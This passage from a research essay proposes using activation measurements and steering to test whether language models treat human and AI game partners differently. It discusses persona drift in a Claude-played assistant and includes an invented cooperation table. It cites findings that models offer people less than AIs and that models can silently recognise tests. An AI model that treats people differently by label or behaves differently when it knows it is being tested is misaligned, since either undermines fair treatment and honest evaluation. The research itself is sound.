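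One of the statistics for this separation is weaker evidence than it looks. It divides the average squared distance between two models' endpoints by the spread of one model's own endpoints, and Ko and Geiping treat a score above 1 as evidence of separation. But the distance includes the spread of both models, so two groups of endpoints with the same centre and spread would score 2. Four of the eight models in the results score less than 2. The paths that separate over time and the repeated runs are better evidence.

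When different models debated each other, their final responses were on average 24% closer together than the responses the same models gave after debating copies of themselves. Claude Haiku moved 27% of the way towards where its partner usually ended up, and GPT-4.1 nano moved 67%. Claude's partners also began to comment more on the conversation.

Every partner in this experiment was an AI, so the experiment can't show how much having a human partner matters. But models wrote differently depending on which AI they debated, so the partner's text must have an effect of its own. Drift doesn't require an AI partner either, since models also drifted in the therapy-like conversations, where the users were apparently human. To isolate the effect of the label, researchers could give a model the same transcript twice, describing the other speaker once as a human and once as an AI, and measure its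 next response.

Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, compared human and automated messages after a software fault affected Paul, a personal assistant character played by Claude Opus 4.5. The software sent Paul's description in the system prompt only on the first turn, although the later conversation stayed in the model's context. The model treated Paul as someone else in 8 of 10 sessions after a single automated status check, but in none of 20 after a conversation with a human. When the software sent the description on every turn, the model stayed in character even after 15 automated checks.

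Unlike the automated checks, the human's messages were also full of material about Paul, so the difference could come from the content of the messages rather than from who sent them. Sending the human's content in an automated message would test this.

The model could also change character without any obvious sign. In 10 sessions without the repeated description, Fraile Navarro sent a message that didn't mention Paul by name, and the model replied normally each time. When then asked who was speaking, it identified itself as Claude in all 10. A label or character that appears only at the start of a long game may likewise stop influencing the model without a visible change in play.

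### Character training in narrow contexts

Lindsey also writes that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This makes it less surprising when a model treats human and AI partners differently. If developers teach consideration mainly through conversations with people, the habit may not carry over to a game against another AI.

If the model is still playing the same assistant but its habit of cooperating doesn't carry over to AI partners, cooperation should drop when the partner is labelled an AI, while the model's position on the assistant direction stays the same. If the label brings out a different character, the position should usually change too. Measuring the position during the game could therefore help distinguish poor generalisation from a change of character.

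### The missing measurement

No published study seems to have used a model's activations to tell whether it takes its partner to be human or AI, or to have compared its position on the assistant direction when the partner is labelled human and when it is labelled AI. Some studies come close. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained models to turn activations into written descriptions, which can reveal a user's gender or occupation when the context implies it. El Yagoubi and colleagues found attention heads that responded to the type of recipient, but did not link them to a character. *As a Language Model* (2026) reports that the formatting that marks chat turns can change how a model refers to itself, and that altering the model's activations can reproduce the change.

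Llama 3.3 70B would be a good model to start with. Lu and colleagues have found its assistant direction, and Araujo and Uhlig found that it offered people 22 percentage points less than AIs in the ultimatum game. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) describes how to measure traits such as willingness to take risks from activations at the same model's 48th layer. Risk-taking could serve as the unrelated trait that should change if the whole character changes.

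The first measurement would come at the end of the prompt, just before the model writes anything. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that this was the best place to look for hidden signs that a model recognised a test. Even there, the best method had a median score of only 0.66, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Lu and colleagues calculated their direction from whole answers, so researchers should recalculate it for this point.

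At this point, the same prompt produces almost the same activations in every run. A model that later plays the assistant in 80% of runs and a strategist in 20% therefore has only one position here. Researchers would need to test many rewordings of each prompt to find out whether the labels reliably produce different positions.

A second measurement would come after any reasoning text and immediately before the choice, when the runs will have diverged. If the model plays two distinct characters, the positions should form two clusters, and the choice in each run should depend more on its cluster than on the label.

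A strategist may lie close to the assistant, so the experiment also needs a second direction that separates the two. Researchers could find it by having the model play a considerate assistant in some games and a strategist in others, keeping the partner label the same, and subtracting the average activations in one set of games from those in the other.

They would then set the model to the same position under both labels. For a direction *u* of length 1, the change is

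*h* → *h* + (*p* − *h* · *u*) *u*

where *p* is the average position with a human partner. This leaves everything at right angles to *u* unchanged. With two directions, researchers would first remove any overlap between them, so that correcting one position doesn't disturb the other. In an invented cooperation game, the results might be:

| Activations | Human partner | AI partner | Gap (points) |
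|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 74% | 34% | 40 |
| Same position on both directions | 74% | 66% | 8 |
| Equally large change in random directions | 73% | 35% | 38 |

Here, restoring the position removes 32 of the 40 points, so most of the label's effect appears to depend on the position. With 400 runs per condition, the remaining gap is 8 points, give or take about 6. Conversely, moving the model to its AI-label position should make it cooperate less with humans. If the gap had stayed near 40 points after the positions were made equal, a belief update or a partner-specific norm would be a more likely explanation.

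The intervention is necessary because a difference in activations can accompany a choice without causing it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines this problem in models instructed to answer truthfully or deceptively, where a simple classifier can predict the answer from the activations.

Even a successful restoration could have closed the gap by changing the model's beliefs about its partner. Developers train the assistant mostly in conversations with people, so activations typical of the assistant may also represent the partner as human. Moving the model towards the assistant could then make it treat the AI as a person. Researchers should therefore ask the model, while its activations are changed, who its partner is and how likely that partner is to cooperate. They could also have it play the game of guessing two thirds of the average. If it still guesses lower against AIs, its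 expectations about them probably haven't changed.

A failed restoration would be harder to interpret because, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge, a single direction probably doesn't capture everything about the assistant, and parts of the character may not show up in activations. The three models they tested either had no reasoning training or had their reasoning switched off. For closed models such as Claude and GPT, only the developers can run the same test.
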